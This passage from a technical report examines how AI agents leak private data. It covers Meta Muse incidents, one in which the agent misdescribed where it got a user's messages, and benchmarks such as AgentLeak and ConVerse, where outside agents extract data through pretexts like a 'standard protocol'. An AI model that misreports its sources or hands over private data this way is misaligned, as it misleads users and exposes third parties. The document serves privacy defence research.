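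| Muse's Sentinel | Outgoing requests | Approvals, refusals, questions to the user | – |
| Dot at work on a task | Connected apps, memories, websites, its own computer | Messages, bookings and purchases, subject to rules and auto-review | Memories; a view of tasks and recent results |
| Dot doing background research | Connected sources the user permits | Nothing directly to other people | Private notes |
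| Dots' auto-review | The proposed action and the user's instructions | Permission to go ahead, or a block | – |
| Gemini's planner | Mail, files and web pages, after a scan | Requests that pass the link rules and the Action Safety Agent | – |
| Gemini's Policy Guardian | Commands, scripts, file edits, outgoing requests, the user's request, session history | Approval, feedback, a question or a block | The state of the session |
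| Gemini's Action Safety Agent | The user's request, earlier steps, the proposed action | A question to the user, or a block | – |

All three acting agents can access the private history, like the supervised agents that Wen and colleagues tested. The commercial versions have more layers and newer models, so the success rates from those tests don't apply to them, but a failed check could still expose the whole history.

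Of the three, Muse has the clearest boundary around credentials, and its maker promises users the fullest record. Only dots have a mode that removes the agent's ability to send while it reads. Gemini's Action Safety Agent checks high-impact actions even after the user has chosen "Always allow". Dots' auto-review is a similar safeguard that applies on top of the user's Custom Rules.

### Messages that Muse was not supposed to have

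Jason Aten, a columnist for *Inc.*, was testing Muse on a Mac mini and an iPhone when it suggested an article about his decision not to buy the new iPhone. He had discussed the decision only in private texts with his podcast co-host. Aten says he had never let Muse read his messages. When he asked how it knew, Muse replied that the Mac app could see incoming notifications but that it had no access to his chat history. The Tom's Hardware article *Meta's Muse AI agent accused of accessing sensitive user data* reports that Aten then found Muse copying the Mac's Messages database, and that it had reached row 187,462.

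Meta said that access to messages was opt-in, but admitted that the agent had misdescribed its source. Aten says he never granted full disk access, the Mac permission that a program should need to read that database. It remained unclear how Muse gained access.

If Aten is right, a boundary on the Mac failed, but if Meta is right, Aten gave a permission without understanding it. The isolated virtual machine did not help in either case because it limits what Muse can do with data after it arrives, and the dispute is about what Muse collected from the Mac. Muse's explanation was wrong whichever side is right, so Aten needed a record written by something other than the agent, which he found only by searching his own computer.

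A second case concerns Signal, an end-to-end encrypted messaging app. A Meta employee reported that Muse had reminded her to answer her sister's Signal message, although she had never connected Signal to Muse. A colleague replied that on Android phones, Muse had permission to access notifications by default. Reuters worked with Signal and the AI Now Institute, a research non-profit, to reproduce this, and its report ran in The Straits Times as *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*.

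The testers asked Muse to read Signal messages. On Android, Muse took the text from notifications. On an Apple laptop, it combined screenshots with Apple's accessibility tools. Both routes bypassed Meta's Connector tool, where users choose which apps to share. An iPhone blocked the same requests.

Meta called the examples isolated incidents and said Muse can access other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant. Google likewise said that people must deliberately allow an app to see Android notifications. That may be accurate, but permission to see notifications covers whatever any app displays in them, including messages from people who never gave permission. Signal's encryption doesn't prevent this, because it no longer protects a message once the phone displays it.

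Nothing limited a permission to the purpose it was granted for. If Maya let Muse read her notifications so that it could tell her when a restaurant confirms a booking, Muse would also see her clinic's reminders. Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, wants app makers to be able to mark their apps as off-limits to agents, and operating systems to enforce this. Apple has since restricted what developers can do with the Mac's accessibility tools and added permissions specifically for agents. Google said it was considering changes.

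### An address sent under "allow always"

In the case *The Guardian* reported in September, Muse gave a buyer the home address of its user, Matt Robb. He had chosen an "allow always" setting and misunderstood what it covered. The setting gave Muse permission to share the address, but as he understood it, he had never agreed to send a stranger to his door.

In this case, the user had switched off the boundary without realising. A standing permission for a kind of action, such as replying to buyers, does not limit what the replies contain. Sharing an address can be appropriate in a sale once the seller has accepted an offer and arranged a collection, but not before. A useful rule would therefore have to name the information and the condition for releasing it, as well as the action.

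Google's continued checks under "Always allow" help with part of this problem. They might not have caught Robb's case, because a short message containing an address looks much less serious than a purchase.

In another report, which gives few details, a Meta employee said Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. Meta promises that Muse will check before a purchase, so either the check didn't work or an earlier approval covered more than the employee knew.

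### Other people's bank balances, or invented ones

Some Meta employees feared that Muse was mixing up accounts. One, who used it for fishing weather and tides, received an extra line listing a Capital One balance of $2,722.58 and a Charles Schwab balance of $5,899.57. He had never discussed banking with Muse. Others received messages about a childcare request, career advice and product orders that had nothing to do with them, often worded as replies to questions they hadn't asked.

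Meta says that many of these messages were hallucinations, made up by the model, and that it has already dealt with them. Reuters could not establish whether the balances belonged to real people. Exact figures don't prove that they did, since a language model can invent a balance to the cent as easily as a round one. An earlier incident also gives some reason to doubt Meta's explanation. In late September, a member of the Muse team attributed a similar report to a temporary glitch that the company had fixed the same day, but the message about bank balances came after that.

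If the data was real, the separation between users failed, though not necessarily at the virtual machine. Sheasha says Muse sends limited data out of the machine for inference, the step in which the language model produces its reply. Separate storage for each user can't prevent a mix-up on servers that handle many users' requests. If Muse invented the data, no private information leaked, but the user had no way of knowing that.

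A log could distinguish an invention from a leak. Each message to a user should match a model reply in that user's own session, and each fact in the message should come from a source the agent read. A bank balance with no source would suggest that the agent made it up, while a reply recorded in someone else's session would suggest a leak.

Tom's Hardware reported that Muse could run terminal commands on its host, and that this had revealed the model of the server's processor. This is probably harmless. Programs inside a container can normally read the processor's model, so that discovery alone doesn't show that anyone escaped from the runtime cell.

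### The Muse Confidential VM

Maya's history is also meant to be private from Meta staff. In the launch version of Muse, company policy restricts their access to a user's machine, but encryption does not prevent it. In September, Meta promised a Muse Confidential VM for "later this year". It would encrypt the whole machine, including the user's data and conversations, with a key that only the user holds. Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had recruited Moxie Marlinspike, the founder of Signal, to design it.

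It did not ship with the launch. About a week later, AI Central reported that Meta intended to publish the design and submit it to independent security audits, but had given no timeline for either. The audits matter because Trail of Bits found flaws in the comparable system Meta built for WhatsApp. Encrypting the machine protects only what stays on it, so Meta would also have to equally protect the text it sends out for inference.

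A Confidential VM would keep Maya's treatment records from Meta's employees, and perhaps from a court that orders Meta to produce them. It would not protect the records from a restaurant's page that hijacks Muse, because Muse works inside the encryption and can read the records.

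## How much private data leaks between agents in tests

Google published no success rates for its tests of Gemini, and figures on how often agents leak private data come mostly from researchers' benchmarks. Leak rates in these benchmarks range from under 1% to 96%, but the benchmarks test different models and count leaks differently. Some report the share of private facts that an agent revealed, while others count a whole run as a leak if the agent revealed a single fact.

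### What a leakage test needs

To test Maya's assistant, researchers would plant private facts, such as her treatment dates, in the records the agents can read. They would list which facts each recipient may have, let the agents book the dinner, and search the messages for facts sent to anyone not allowed to have them. They would also score the booking, because an assistant could avoid leaks by sending no messages at all.

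*PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 265 workplace scenarios in which each fact is labelled by whether the task needs it and which users may see it. When other people checked the labels, they agreed with 86.5% of the labels for task need and 80.6% of the labels for who may see a fact. A small difference between two systems' results can therefore depend on whose labels the researchers used.

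Finding the leaks is difficult too, because models paraphrase. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) compared detectors on 1,000 passages. A search for planted marker strings found 8% of the leaks. Adding patterns for data such as card numbers and diagnosis codes raised this to 18%, and adding a language model as a judge raised it to 93%.

### Where judges go wrong

If Maya's assistant tells her colleague that she has "a regular appointment on some Thursdays", it has revealed part of the secret, and the colleague may guess the rest. Whether this counts as a leak depends on the judge's instructions.

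In *Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026), a judge breaks each fact into components. A disclosure is full if the message explicitly states every component and partial if it states only some. The judge ignores anything that is only implied, and the main results count only full disclosures, so they would leave out the message about Maya's Thursdays.

*Disclosure Audits for LLM Agents* (Das, Sandler and Fioretto, 2025; first titled *Beyond Jailbreaking*) also counts implied disclosures. An attacking model guesses the secret 20 times from slightly altered copies of the conversation. The secret counts as leaked if the model gives the same correct answer often enough. In one conversation, an agent mentioned that a patient took sertraline, an antidepressant, and the model correctly inferred depression. But the model also guessed a condition for every patient who had none, because it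 mistook general talk about mental health for evidence of one.

Judges also need a cut-off. AgentLeak's judge scores how closely a passage matches a private fact and counts a leak above 0.72. It missed 7.4% of the leaks and wrongly flagged about 5% of the clean passages. El Yagoubi and colleagues call their leakage rates lower bounds because of the misses, but false alarms push the rates up, and a long run has more passages that could be wrongly flagged. An expert who reviewed 100 of the reported leaks confirmed 94.

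A cut-off doesn't transfer well from one judge to another. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (Ogundoyin and Ikram, 2026) reused AgentLeak's scenarios with a different judge. With a cut-off of 0.72, that judge missed 6 of 32 leaks in a human-labelled sample, and with a cut-off of 0.50 it missed 2.

### AgentLeak's seven channels

AgentLeak, published in February 2026, contains 1,000 invented tasks, divided equally between healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. A typical task comes with 29 private facts, of which the agents need three. Half the tasks include an attack.

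El Yagoubi and colleagues ran each task on five models, once with a single agent and once with a coordinator that delegates to a worker. This produced 4,979 usable pairs of runs. They measured three channels in all of them and the others on a much smaller scale:

| Channel | Example from Maya's dinner | Evidence | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final output | The confirmation Maya reads | All runs | 27.2% |
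| Agent messages | The history agent's note to the task agent | All runs | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | A saved note about her free evenings | All runs | 46.7% |
| Tool inputs | The query sent to a restaurant search | 100 tasks per model | 62% to 86%, depending on the model |
| Logs | A record of the agents' reasoning | 100 tasks per model | Higher than for tool inputs; 85% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Tool outputs | The calendar's reply | One run per model in a deliberately flawed demonstration app | One leak in each run |
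| Files | A saved itinerary | Demonstration only | No rate given |

All five models leaked private data more often in agent messages than in their final output. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked least often, in 28.1% of runs through agent messages and 3.3% through the final output. GPT-4o leaked in 76.8% and 17.2% of runs, and Mistral Large in 96.2% and 47.5%. These models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

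### Why checking the output isn't enough

The pair of agents leaked something through at least one of the three main channels in 68.9% of runs. It leaked in the final output in only 27.2% of runs, compared with 43.2% for the single agent, so dividing the work looks like an improvement if only the final output is checked. In 41.7% of all runs, the pair leaked through an internal channel but not in the final output. The paper describes this figure as the share of violations that an output check misses, but it is a share of all runs. An output check would miss about 60% of the runs that leaked.

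Maya's confirmation could read "Table for two, Tuesday, 7:30" even if the history agent had sent the task agent her whole clinic letter.

Defences that check only the final output also miss internal leaks. In tests with no attacker, on tasks chosen to provoke disclosure, an output filter cut leaks in the final output from 48% to 1% but left internal leaks at 31%. A privacy instruction reduced internal leaks only to 29%, and giving the agents separate roles reduced them to 28%.

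Attacks made little difference to how often agents leaked private data, because the agents mostly overshared by default. Agent messages leaked data in 69.3% of runs without an attack, 70.6% with a weak one and 66.3% with a strong one. El Yagoubi and colleagues also ran a smaller test of four agent frameworks and found rates of 28% to 35%. They attribute the gap to attacks, but their own breakdown by attack strength contradicts that explanation.

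AgentLeak mainly measures failures of data minimisation, not breaches of confidentiality, so these figures don't mean that an outsider learned the secret in two thirds of the runs. Its main runs also had no gate, so the agents could write anything to each other.

In a separate test of 120 tasks, the researchers added a program that masked any private fact not allowed on a given internal channel. Internal leakage fell from 31.5% to 2.4%, and task success fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. Banning all sharing of sensitive data between agents lowered task success much more, to between 35% and 65% in another set of 50 tasks.

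### What happens with more agents

Ogundoyin and Ikram ran 485 of AgentLeak's scenarios in six layouts with two to ten agents. The share of scenarios with a leak stayed between 60.6% and 62.8%, but the private facts reached more agents. Without an attack, those facts reached an agent outside the original pair in 35.3% of scenarios when one coordinator directed six workers, and in 49.9% when seven agents formed a two-level hierarchy.

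Agents disclosed the private fact in 25.9% of the turns that asked them to confirm something, compared with at most 2.7% for any other kind of turn. Maya's task agent could unintentionally cause such a leak by asking the history agent to confirm why Thursday is unavailable.

Ogundoyin and Ikram then built a filter that checks who is about to receive each private fact. It cut unauthorised disclosure from 96.7% to 29.3% and preserved 94.1% of the disclosures the rules allowed. Redacting every detected fact reduced unauthorised disclosure to a similar 28.3%, but preserved only 20.5% of the allowed disclosures.

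In 95.5% of the cases that still leaked, the detector had missed the private fact. A gate that accepts only dinner slots would avoid this kind of failure.

Gupta and colleagues compared one agent that could read every user's data with separate agents that could each read only one user's. Dividing the data substantially reduced privacy violations, largely because the agents shared less of everything, including what the task needed. Every task could be solved without breaking a privacy rule, so the loss of usefulness came from the agents' choices. The agents were also more likely to pass on inappropriate facts that looked relevant to the task, as Maya's treatment dates would to an agent choosing an evening.

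### ConVerse: talking to an outside agent

The two agents in AgentLeak belong to the same system, so its developer can put a gate between them and log both sides. An outside agent works for someone else, so the developer controls only one side of the conversation. The outside agent can adapt its questions to each answer, and it keeps whatever it learns.

*CONVERSE* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2026) tests this second situation with the 864 attacks that Abdelnabi and colleagues used on their firewalls. The assistant can read a user's emails, calendar and financial and medical records. There are 12 invented users, four each for travel, home purchases and insurance. Of the attacks, 611 target private data and 253 target the assistant's actions, for example by trying to get it to cancel a policy.

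In the conversations the researchers examined closely, the outside agent typically gave useful advice first, then asked for private data in the second or third turn. It often cited a "standard protocol", and the assistants never asked for proof.

The table shows how often privacy attacks succeeded. The last column is the share of the travel plan's required parts that the assistant completed:

| Model | Travel | All three domains | Travel plan completed |
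|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.5% | 84.7% | 96.6% |
| Grok 3 | 68.0% | – | 99.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.2% | – | 90.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.8% | 72.9% | 95.2% |
| o3-mini | 53.4% | 60.4% | 75.5% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 32.5% | – | 65.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.6% | 37.9% | 83.1% |

Gomaa and colleagues conclude that more capable models leak more, but the link is weak. Claude Sonnet 4 and o3-mini leaked about equally often on the travel task, although Claude completed far more of the plan. Claude also gave in to far fewer of the security attacks, so resisting harmful actions is a different skill from keeping secrets.

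The researchers broke down Claude Sonnet 4's results for two domains by type of data:

| Type of data | Insurance | Home purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Useful to the task, but only in less detail | 94.1% | 90.9% |
| Related to the task, but private | 83.2% | 77.8% |
| Unrelated to the task | 57.7% | 71.7% |
| Health | 96.2% | 50.0% |
| Financial | 65.8% | 87.9% |
| Business | 92.5% | 85.7% |
| Government ID | 68.8% | 83.3% |
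| Personal | 84.5% | 77.9% |

The first three rows group the attacks by relevance, and the other five group the same attacks by subject. Some groups are small, and the 50% for health data in home purchases has a margin of error of 28 points.

The data that leaked most was information the provider needed, but in less detail. In one conversation, the outside agent asked about recent purchases of outdoor gear, supposedly for a safety assessment. The assistant gave the dates, prices, shop and city, when it could have said only that the user had her own climbing and diving equipment.

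The judge had the exact private passages to look for, which made leaks easier to identify, and a human check of 80 privacy verdicts found no errors. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge instead of GPT-5 changed most travel results only slightly, but lowered GPT-5's measured leakage rate from 88.5% to 81.6%.

Telling Gemini 2.5 Pro to consider whether each disclosure was necessary reduced the success rate of privacy attacks on it from 67.2% to 43.5%. Abdelnabi and colleagues' firewalls reduced GPT-5's leaks far more. Shim and colleagues used FlowSeal to limit leakage to 3.3% of the private items in 571 cases adapted from ConVerse.

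### Audits with a persistent attacker

ConVerse's outside agent gives up after a few refusals, but the attacker that Das and colleagues built can continue for 100 turns, revising its plan after each reply. The target agent holds someone's records. Each item has a label showing whether the agent may disclose it, but nothing prevents the agent from ignoring the labels.

In the insurance scenario, the best version of the attacker extracted a patient's family medical history in 75% of conversations. An earlier single-turn attack, repeated the same number of times, succeeded in 15%. In an interview-scheduling scenario similar to Maya's, the new attackers learned about confidential meetings in 35% to 45% of conversations and about other job interviews in 55%, while two earlier attacks extracted neither. So an agent that passes a simple test may still be easy to exploit.

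The success rate also depended on the attacking model. Against the same defending agent, an attacker that planned several steps ahead succeeded 55% of the time with an 8-billion-parameter model and 90% with a 70-billion-parameter one. When the secret was a mental health condition and implied disclosures counted as leaks, the attacker succeeded 70% of the time.

Each result comes from only 20 people's records, so the true rate behind the 75% could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 89%. The auditing model raised no false alarms about explicit leaks, but it missed one leak in each of the two family-history tests.

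Limiting the number of turns in a conversation could be a simple precaution. Honest conversations finished in two to five turns, whereas in one test the planning attacker was most likely to succeed after 10 to 20. If Maya's gate ended a restaurant conversation after six turns, it would rarely interrupt an honest booking. The limit would help less against an attacker that improvises, which was most dangerous at the start.

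### Loose Lips: leaks without an attacker

Loose Lips, published in October 2026, measures leaks without an attacker. Two agents, each with its own user's memories, discuss an ordinary matter, such as one user's application to a landlord. The benchmark has 4,410 such pairings, based on 10 invented people with an average of 147 personal facts each. Sharma and colleagues tested seven open models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 families as the agent that starts the conversation.

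Over six rounds, Llama 3.1 8B fully disclosed about 0.9% of the facts that were inappropriate for the task, and a small Qwen3 reasoning model disclosed about 4%. These rates are much lower than AgentLeak's, but they are percentages of facts, so a low rate can still mean several disclosures. If 100 of a person's facts are inappropriate for a task, 4% means four disclosures in one conversation.

Models that shared more of the information the task needed generally also leaked more private data. Replacing the receiving model barely changed the results.

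Longer conversations increased leakage for some models but not others. The table compares leakage in six-round and one-round conversations, then compares six-round leakage with and without a privacy instruction. It gives ratios and percentage changes instead of rates because the paper reports the rates on two scales that differ by a factor of ten.

| Model | Growth from one round to six, no instruction | Growth with the privacy instruction | Effect of the instruction at six rounds |
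|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, reasoning | 3.1 times | 1.5 times | 43% less leakage |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning | None | None | 16% less |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4 times | 1.5 times | 4% more |

Most models leaked private data at the highest rate in the first two rounds of a six-round conversation. The total can still grow in later rounds, because each one may add a new fact.

The privacy instruction tells the agent to apply contextual integrity and share a fact only if its owner could reasonably expect that use. Sharma and colleagues report that the instruction reduced leakage by an average of about 61% across all seven models, with almost no loss of task-relevant information. The reductions were smaller for the three models in the table.

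A prompt that told agents to share every necessary piece of information "without sharing any unnecessary or private information" increased leakage by 39%. The agents evidently responded more to the demand for completeness than to the limit. The tests did not include an instruction based purely on data minimisation, and this prompt was the closest to one.

### Comparing the results

| Test | Setting | Attacker | Channel | Rate | Protection |
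|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLeak, main runs | Two agents of one system | In half the tasks | Final output; agent messages; memory | 27.2%; 68.8%; 46.7% of runs | None in the basic set-up |
| AgentLeak with masking | Two agents of one system | In two thirds of the tasks | Messages and memory | 31.5% → 2.4% | Enforced |
| AgentLeak scenarios in larger systems | Seven agents in a hierarchy | None | Messages to added agents | 49.9% of scenarios | None |
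| ConVerse | Assistant and outside agent | Yes | Messages to the outside agent | 37.9% to 84.7% of attacks | The model's judgement |
| ConVerse with two firewalls, GPT-5 | Assistant and outside agent | Yes | Messages to the outside agent | 84.7% → 10.2% of attacks | Enforced |
| FlowSeal on adapted ConVerse cases | Assistant and outside party | Yes | Messages and shared documents | 3.3% of private items | Enforced |
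| Disclosure audits, explicit leaks | Agent and outside agent | Yes, up to 100 turns | Replies | 35% to 90% of conversations | Instruction |
| Loose Lips | Two users' agents | None | Messages | About 0.9% to 4% of inappropriate facts | None or an instruction |

The rates in different rows can't be ranked against each other. AgentLeak counts runs, ConVerse counts attacks and Loose Lips counts facts, so the same conversation could score 100% in one test and 4% in another. MNC measures excess leakage, which leaves out anything an attacker could learn from the public result. The recipients differ too, and a leak to a worker agent inside Maya's assistant is much less serious than a leak to a restaurant. Even FlowSeal's 3.3% and the firewalls' 10.2% aren't comparable, because the researchers changed the format of the cases and used another model.

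Comparisons within one test are more reliable than comparisons across tests. Within tests, enforced boundaries reduced leakage far more than instructions did. In AgentLeak, a privacy instruction reduced internal leakage by about two points, while masking removed nearly all of it, though on a different set of tasks. AirGapAgent's tests of an enforced boundary support the same conclusion.

None of these tests covers a whole assistant. Lahjouji and Colaco note that a system can pass separate benchmarks for databases, memory and injection and still leak data along a path that crosses all three. For example, Maya's history agent might read a treatment date in her calendar and save it to a shared memory, and a week later the task agent might retrieve it and send it to a restaurant.

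## What can be learned without reading the history

Searching an agent's messages for leaked facts won't catch facts the recipient works out. Maya's rules let her assistant tell the colleague which evenings she is free and tell the restaurant about raw food. Anyone who learns both can make a good guess about her illness, even though each message followed the rules.

### How two harmless answers combine

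Bayes' rule shows how good the guess is. It multiplies the odds that Maya is ill by how much likelier each clue is if she is ill than if she isn't. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 1% of people like Maya have the illness. Of those who have it, 60% are busy every third Thursday and 85% avoid raw food. Among everyone else, the figures are 2% and 5%. The clues are therefore 30 and 17 times likelier if she is ill:

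odds = (1 / 99) × 30 × 17 ≈ 5.2 to 1

The same calculation for 100,000 people looks like this:

| Group | Ill | Not ill | Share who are ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000 | 99,000 | 1% |
| Busy every third Thursday | 600 | 1,980 | 23% |
| Also avoid raw food | 510 | 99 | 84% |

The restaurant, which knows only about the raw food, can infer a 15% chance of illness. The last row of the table assumes that the clues are independent once we know whether someone is ill, but they might not be, since pregnancy can lead to both regular appointments and avoiding raw fish. If 20% of the healthy people in the Thursday group avoided raw food, instead of 5%, the chance of illness would be 56%, still far above the initial 1%.

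Not telling the colleague about the diet leaves their estimate at 23%. Offering dates for only one week lowers it much further. If 50% of ill people and 40% of others are busy on any given Thursday, one missing Thursday raises the estimate from 1% to about 1.2%. But the assistant can't control everything the colleague learns, because the colleague will be at the dinner and can see what Maya orders.

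### Clues that an assistant volunteers

Assistants often supply such clues without being asked. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave five recent models a user's memories, including three records that pointed to something sensitive, such as pregnancy, diabetes or money trouble. Each model then answered a routine message about a hotel, a journey or a meal. Another model read the reply and made up to three guesses about the sender.

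The researchers counted only tasks that the assistant could complete without the sensitive records. They also subtracted the correct guesses that the second model made when those records were absent. The table shows how often at least one of five replies stated the sensitive fact or allowed the second model to infer it:

| Model | Stated, ordinary prompt | Inferred, ordinary prompt | Stated, privacy prompt | Inferred, privacy prompt |
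|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.3% | 40.8% | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 26.1% | 0.9% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7% | 19.4% | 0.0% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.0% | 55.7% | 2.9% | 27.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55.2% | 61.3% | 14.7% | 37.4% |

When given a privacy instruction, three of the models almost never named the condition, but they still made requests that pointed to it. For pregnancy, these included requests for fully cooked food, an aisle seat and non-alcoholic drinks. More reasoning also did little to prevent correct guesses. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-6.1 Sol stated the fact in 18.1% of cases at low effort and 4.9% at high effort, but the recipient's first guess was right in 42.2% of cases at low effort and still in 35.4% at high effort.

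A task agent without the records can't volunteer these clues. Huang and colleagues suggest filtering memories by what the task needs, but they didn't test this. In *Indistinguishable Agents*, He, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested AirGapAgent, which filters this way, and a training method of their own. To measure noninterference, they created pairs of users who wanted the same thing but had different private lives. An observer model read everything the shop or the message's recipient could see, then guessed which of the two users the agent was working for.

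They report the observer's advantage on a scale from 0, which is no better than guessing, to 100, which is always right:

| Arrangement | Shopping tasks completed | Shop's advantage | Message recipient's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 58.6% | 80.9 | 59.1 |
| AirGapAgent | 35.2% | 1.2 | 54.2 |
| Training for the task only | 87.7% | 91.0 | 54.9 |
| Training to act alike for both users | 83.8% | 3.1 | 19.4 |

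An advantage of 80.9 means the observer was right about 90% of the time, and 3.1 means about 52%. AirGapAgent almost stopped the leak to the shop, but the agent completed far fewer tasks. It barely helped with messages. A judge still found sensitive details in 57.7% of them, which the minimiser had evidently let through. Training the agent to act the same way for both users worked better overall, though He and colleagues tried it only on a small open model, Qwen3-8B, in simulated settings.

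They also prove that some leakage is unavoidable. Let *S* be the private fact, *C* the information the task has to reveal and *V* everything the observer sees. If the observer can read *C* from *V*, then

*I*(*S*; *V*) = *I*(*S*; *C*) + *I*(*S*; *V* | *C*),

where *I* measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Training can reduce the last term, but no agent that completes the task can reduce *I*(*S*; *C*). Maya's free evenings depend on her treatment, so an honest list of them always carries some information about it.

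### Facts held by different agents

The clues may also be spread across several agents, each holding a piece that seems harmless on its own. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) tested this with 119 scenarios. In one, the first agent can match customer numbers to names, another can match those numbers to purchases, and a third holds insurance claims. An attacker who questions all three can learn that John has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test but has no diagnosed heart condition, and infer that he is worried about his heart. The agents also had to answer questions whose combined answers were harmless.

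Patil and colleagues compared six defences:

- Reasoning: each agent thinks step by step about its own data.
- List: the agent also receives a list of sensitive combinations.
- List and record: it also sees the earlier questions.
- Theory of mind: it also estimates what the questioner already knows and could do with the answer.
- Repeated votes: one agent judges each question several times, and a single vote to block is enough.
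- Joint vote: the agents pool their records of questions and answers, and any of them can block.

In each cell, the first figure is the share of sensitive scenarios in which the attacker failed, and the second is the share of harmless ones that succeeded:

| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 31.1% / 68.9% | 34.1% / 65.9% | 70.5% / 63.6% |
| List | 35.8% / 76.4% | 33.7% / 67.3% | 75.9% / 64.4% |
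| List and record | 29.8% / 64.4% | 39.1% / 73.9% | 92.1% / 64.0% |
| Theory of mind | 88.8% / 57.1% | 96.6% / 52.9% | 94.2% / 61.6% |
| Repeated votes | 97.1% / 57.4% | 92.7% / 61.0% | 81.1% / 65.6% |
| Joint vote | 86.5% / 70.2% | 89.9% / 69.7% | 88.0% / 66.3% |

The attacker received a correct plan of what to ask, so these figures are close to a worst case. For the two weaker models, the joint vote gave strong protection and kept more of the useful answers than theory of mind or repeated votes did. GPT-5 blocked 92.1% with only the list and the record of earlier questions, with no loss of usefulness.

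The joint vote has a drawback for Maya, because every agent learns what the others have disclosed, and the pooled record becomes another internal channel. Her gate already receives each answer that the history agent releases, so it could keep the record and check new answers against it. The record still wouldn't include what an outsider had learned elsewhere. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) shows that the problem also arises when agents work in sequence, because individually safe outputs can together reveal a sensitive attribute.

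### An outsider who keeps asking

An outsider can learn private information about a user from a single agent by sending it several requests. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, built an attacker that never asks for private information and can't read the agent's stored profile of the user. It makes ordinary requests and looks at how the agent makes choices that the requests left open. If an agent picks vegetarian restaurants and later orders vegetarian catering, and neither request mentioned diet, the user is probably vegetarian.

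The researchers scored the attacker's conclusions from 0 to 1, penalizing both errors and omissions. With up to 16 follow-up requests, the attack scored 0.62, while the best of seven earlier attacks scored 0.10. The text of the first reply alone was almost no use. On commercial memory services from Google, Amazon and Mem0, the attack averaged 0.50 with three requests, although that test used only 20 facts per service, all of which the researchers knew the service had stored.

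Checking each response separately did little to stop this. After 16 follow-ups, the attacker still reached about 65% of its undefended score against a checker that judges whether each disclosure is appropriate, and about 90% against a theory-of-mind defence. Patil and colleagues' agents had a list of combinations to protect, which a real assistant would seldom have.

A third defence compares each choice with the one the agent would have made without the profile, and withholds the choice if the differences have revealed too much. This lowered the average score to 0.19, but it also made the assistant less helpful, because the choices that suit the user are also the attacker's evidence. On one benchmark of personalised answers, the agent scored 48%, compared with 66% and 68% under the other two defences.

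Separation limits this, because a task agent's choices can reveal only what it knows. Ending conversations early should also help, although Ogundoyin and Ikram found that 62.2% of first-time disclosures in conversations of up to 20 turns happened between the first turn and the third, with no sign of a steady build-up. But they counted protected values that an agent revealed, so their result doesn't cover conclusions that an attacker draws from many harmless choices.

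### Refusals, delays and concessions

A refusal can reveal the answer. Suppose the gate is asked whether a user has medical appointments. If it answers "no" when the user has none and refuses when the user has some, a refusal means "yes". Refusals leak information even when the pattern is imperfect. If the gate refused for 95% of ill users and 5% of the rest (again, invented numbers), a refusal would raise the estimated probability that Maya is ill from 1% to 16%.

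A uniform refusal prevents this. The gate decides whether to refuse based on the question and who is asking, without checking the record, and words every refusal the same way. Identical wording conflicts with the earlier advice that a gate should explain what to remove from a blocked message, unless the gate sends the explanation only to the history agent and gives the task agent the standard refusal. Uniform refusals can't protect an answer the task needs, such as whether Maya is free on Thursday the 14th.

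Xu and colleagues tested MNC, the system that attaches a contract to each answer, against five attackers. One of them could see whether MNC had refused, delegated the work or reached its disclosure limit, so the low leakage figures already account for what an attacker could infer from those signals.

Delays can also reveal private information. If the gate answers routine questions at once but waits for Maya's approval whenever health is involved, the wait reveals the subject. Sending all replies at fixed times, such as every ten minutes, hides most of these delays but makes the booking slower. A two-hour wait for her approval would still stand out.

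In a negotiation, the pattern of concessions can reveal a private limit. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (Rani, 2026) gives the example of Alice, whose agent negotiates an insurance premium with a secret budget of $3,000. The agent offers $2,600, then $2,850, then $2,950, and the other party can guess from the shrinking increases where it will stop.

Rani simulated 3,000 negotiations and trained three models to guess the budget. Their guesses were off by no more than 5% of the budget range in 82% to 83% of cases, whereas always guessing the middle of the range would be that accurate about 10% of the time. Adding random noise to the offers, mostly in the early rounds, cut the models' success rate to between 33% and 40%. It also reduced the share of successful negotiations from 97.0% to 90.4% and made reaching a deal take about 43% longer. The simulated agent's offers move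 directly toward its budget, which makes guessing easier than it might be with a real agent. The noise changes only the offers, so response times need separate protection.

If Maya's assistant resists a date and then accepts it, the colleague learns that there was a movable conflict. The history agent can prevent this by settling the list of dates before the conversation starts and putting them in random order, but the colleague can still notice which dates never appear.

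### Whether differential privacy fits one person

Rani's noise is an application of differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much an output may depend on private data. For two neighbouring versions of the data, *x* and *x*′, and any set of outputs *O*, it requires

Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *O*] ≤ *e*^ε · Pr[*M*(*x*′) ∈ *O*] + δ.

*M* is the randomised program, a smaller ε means more privacy, and δ is a small allowance for failure. If δ is zero, no output can change an observer's odds between the two versions by a factor of more than *e*^ε. (Rani's proof assumes that a public ceiling caps the offers. In the experiments, the private budget capped them, so the formal guarantee doesn't cover the results above.)

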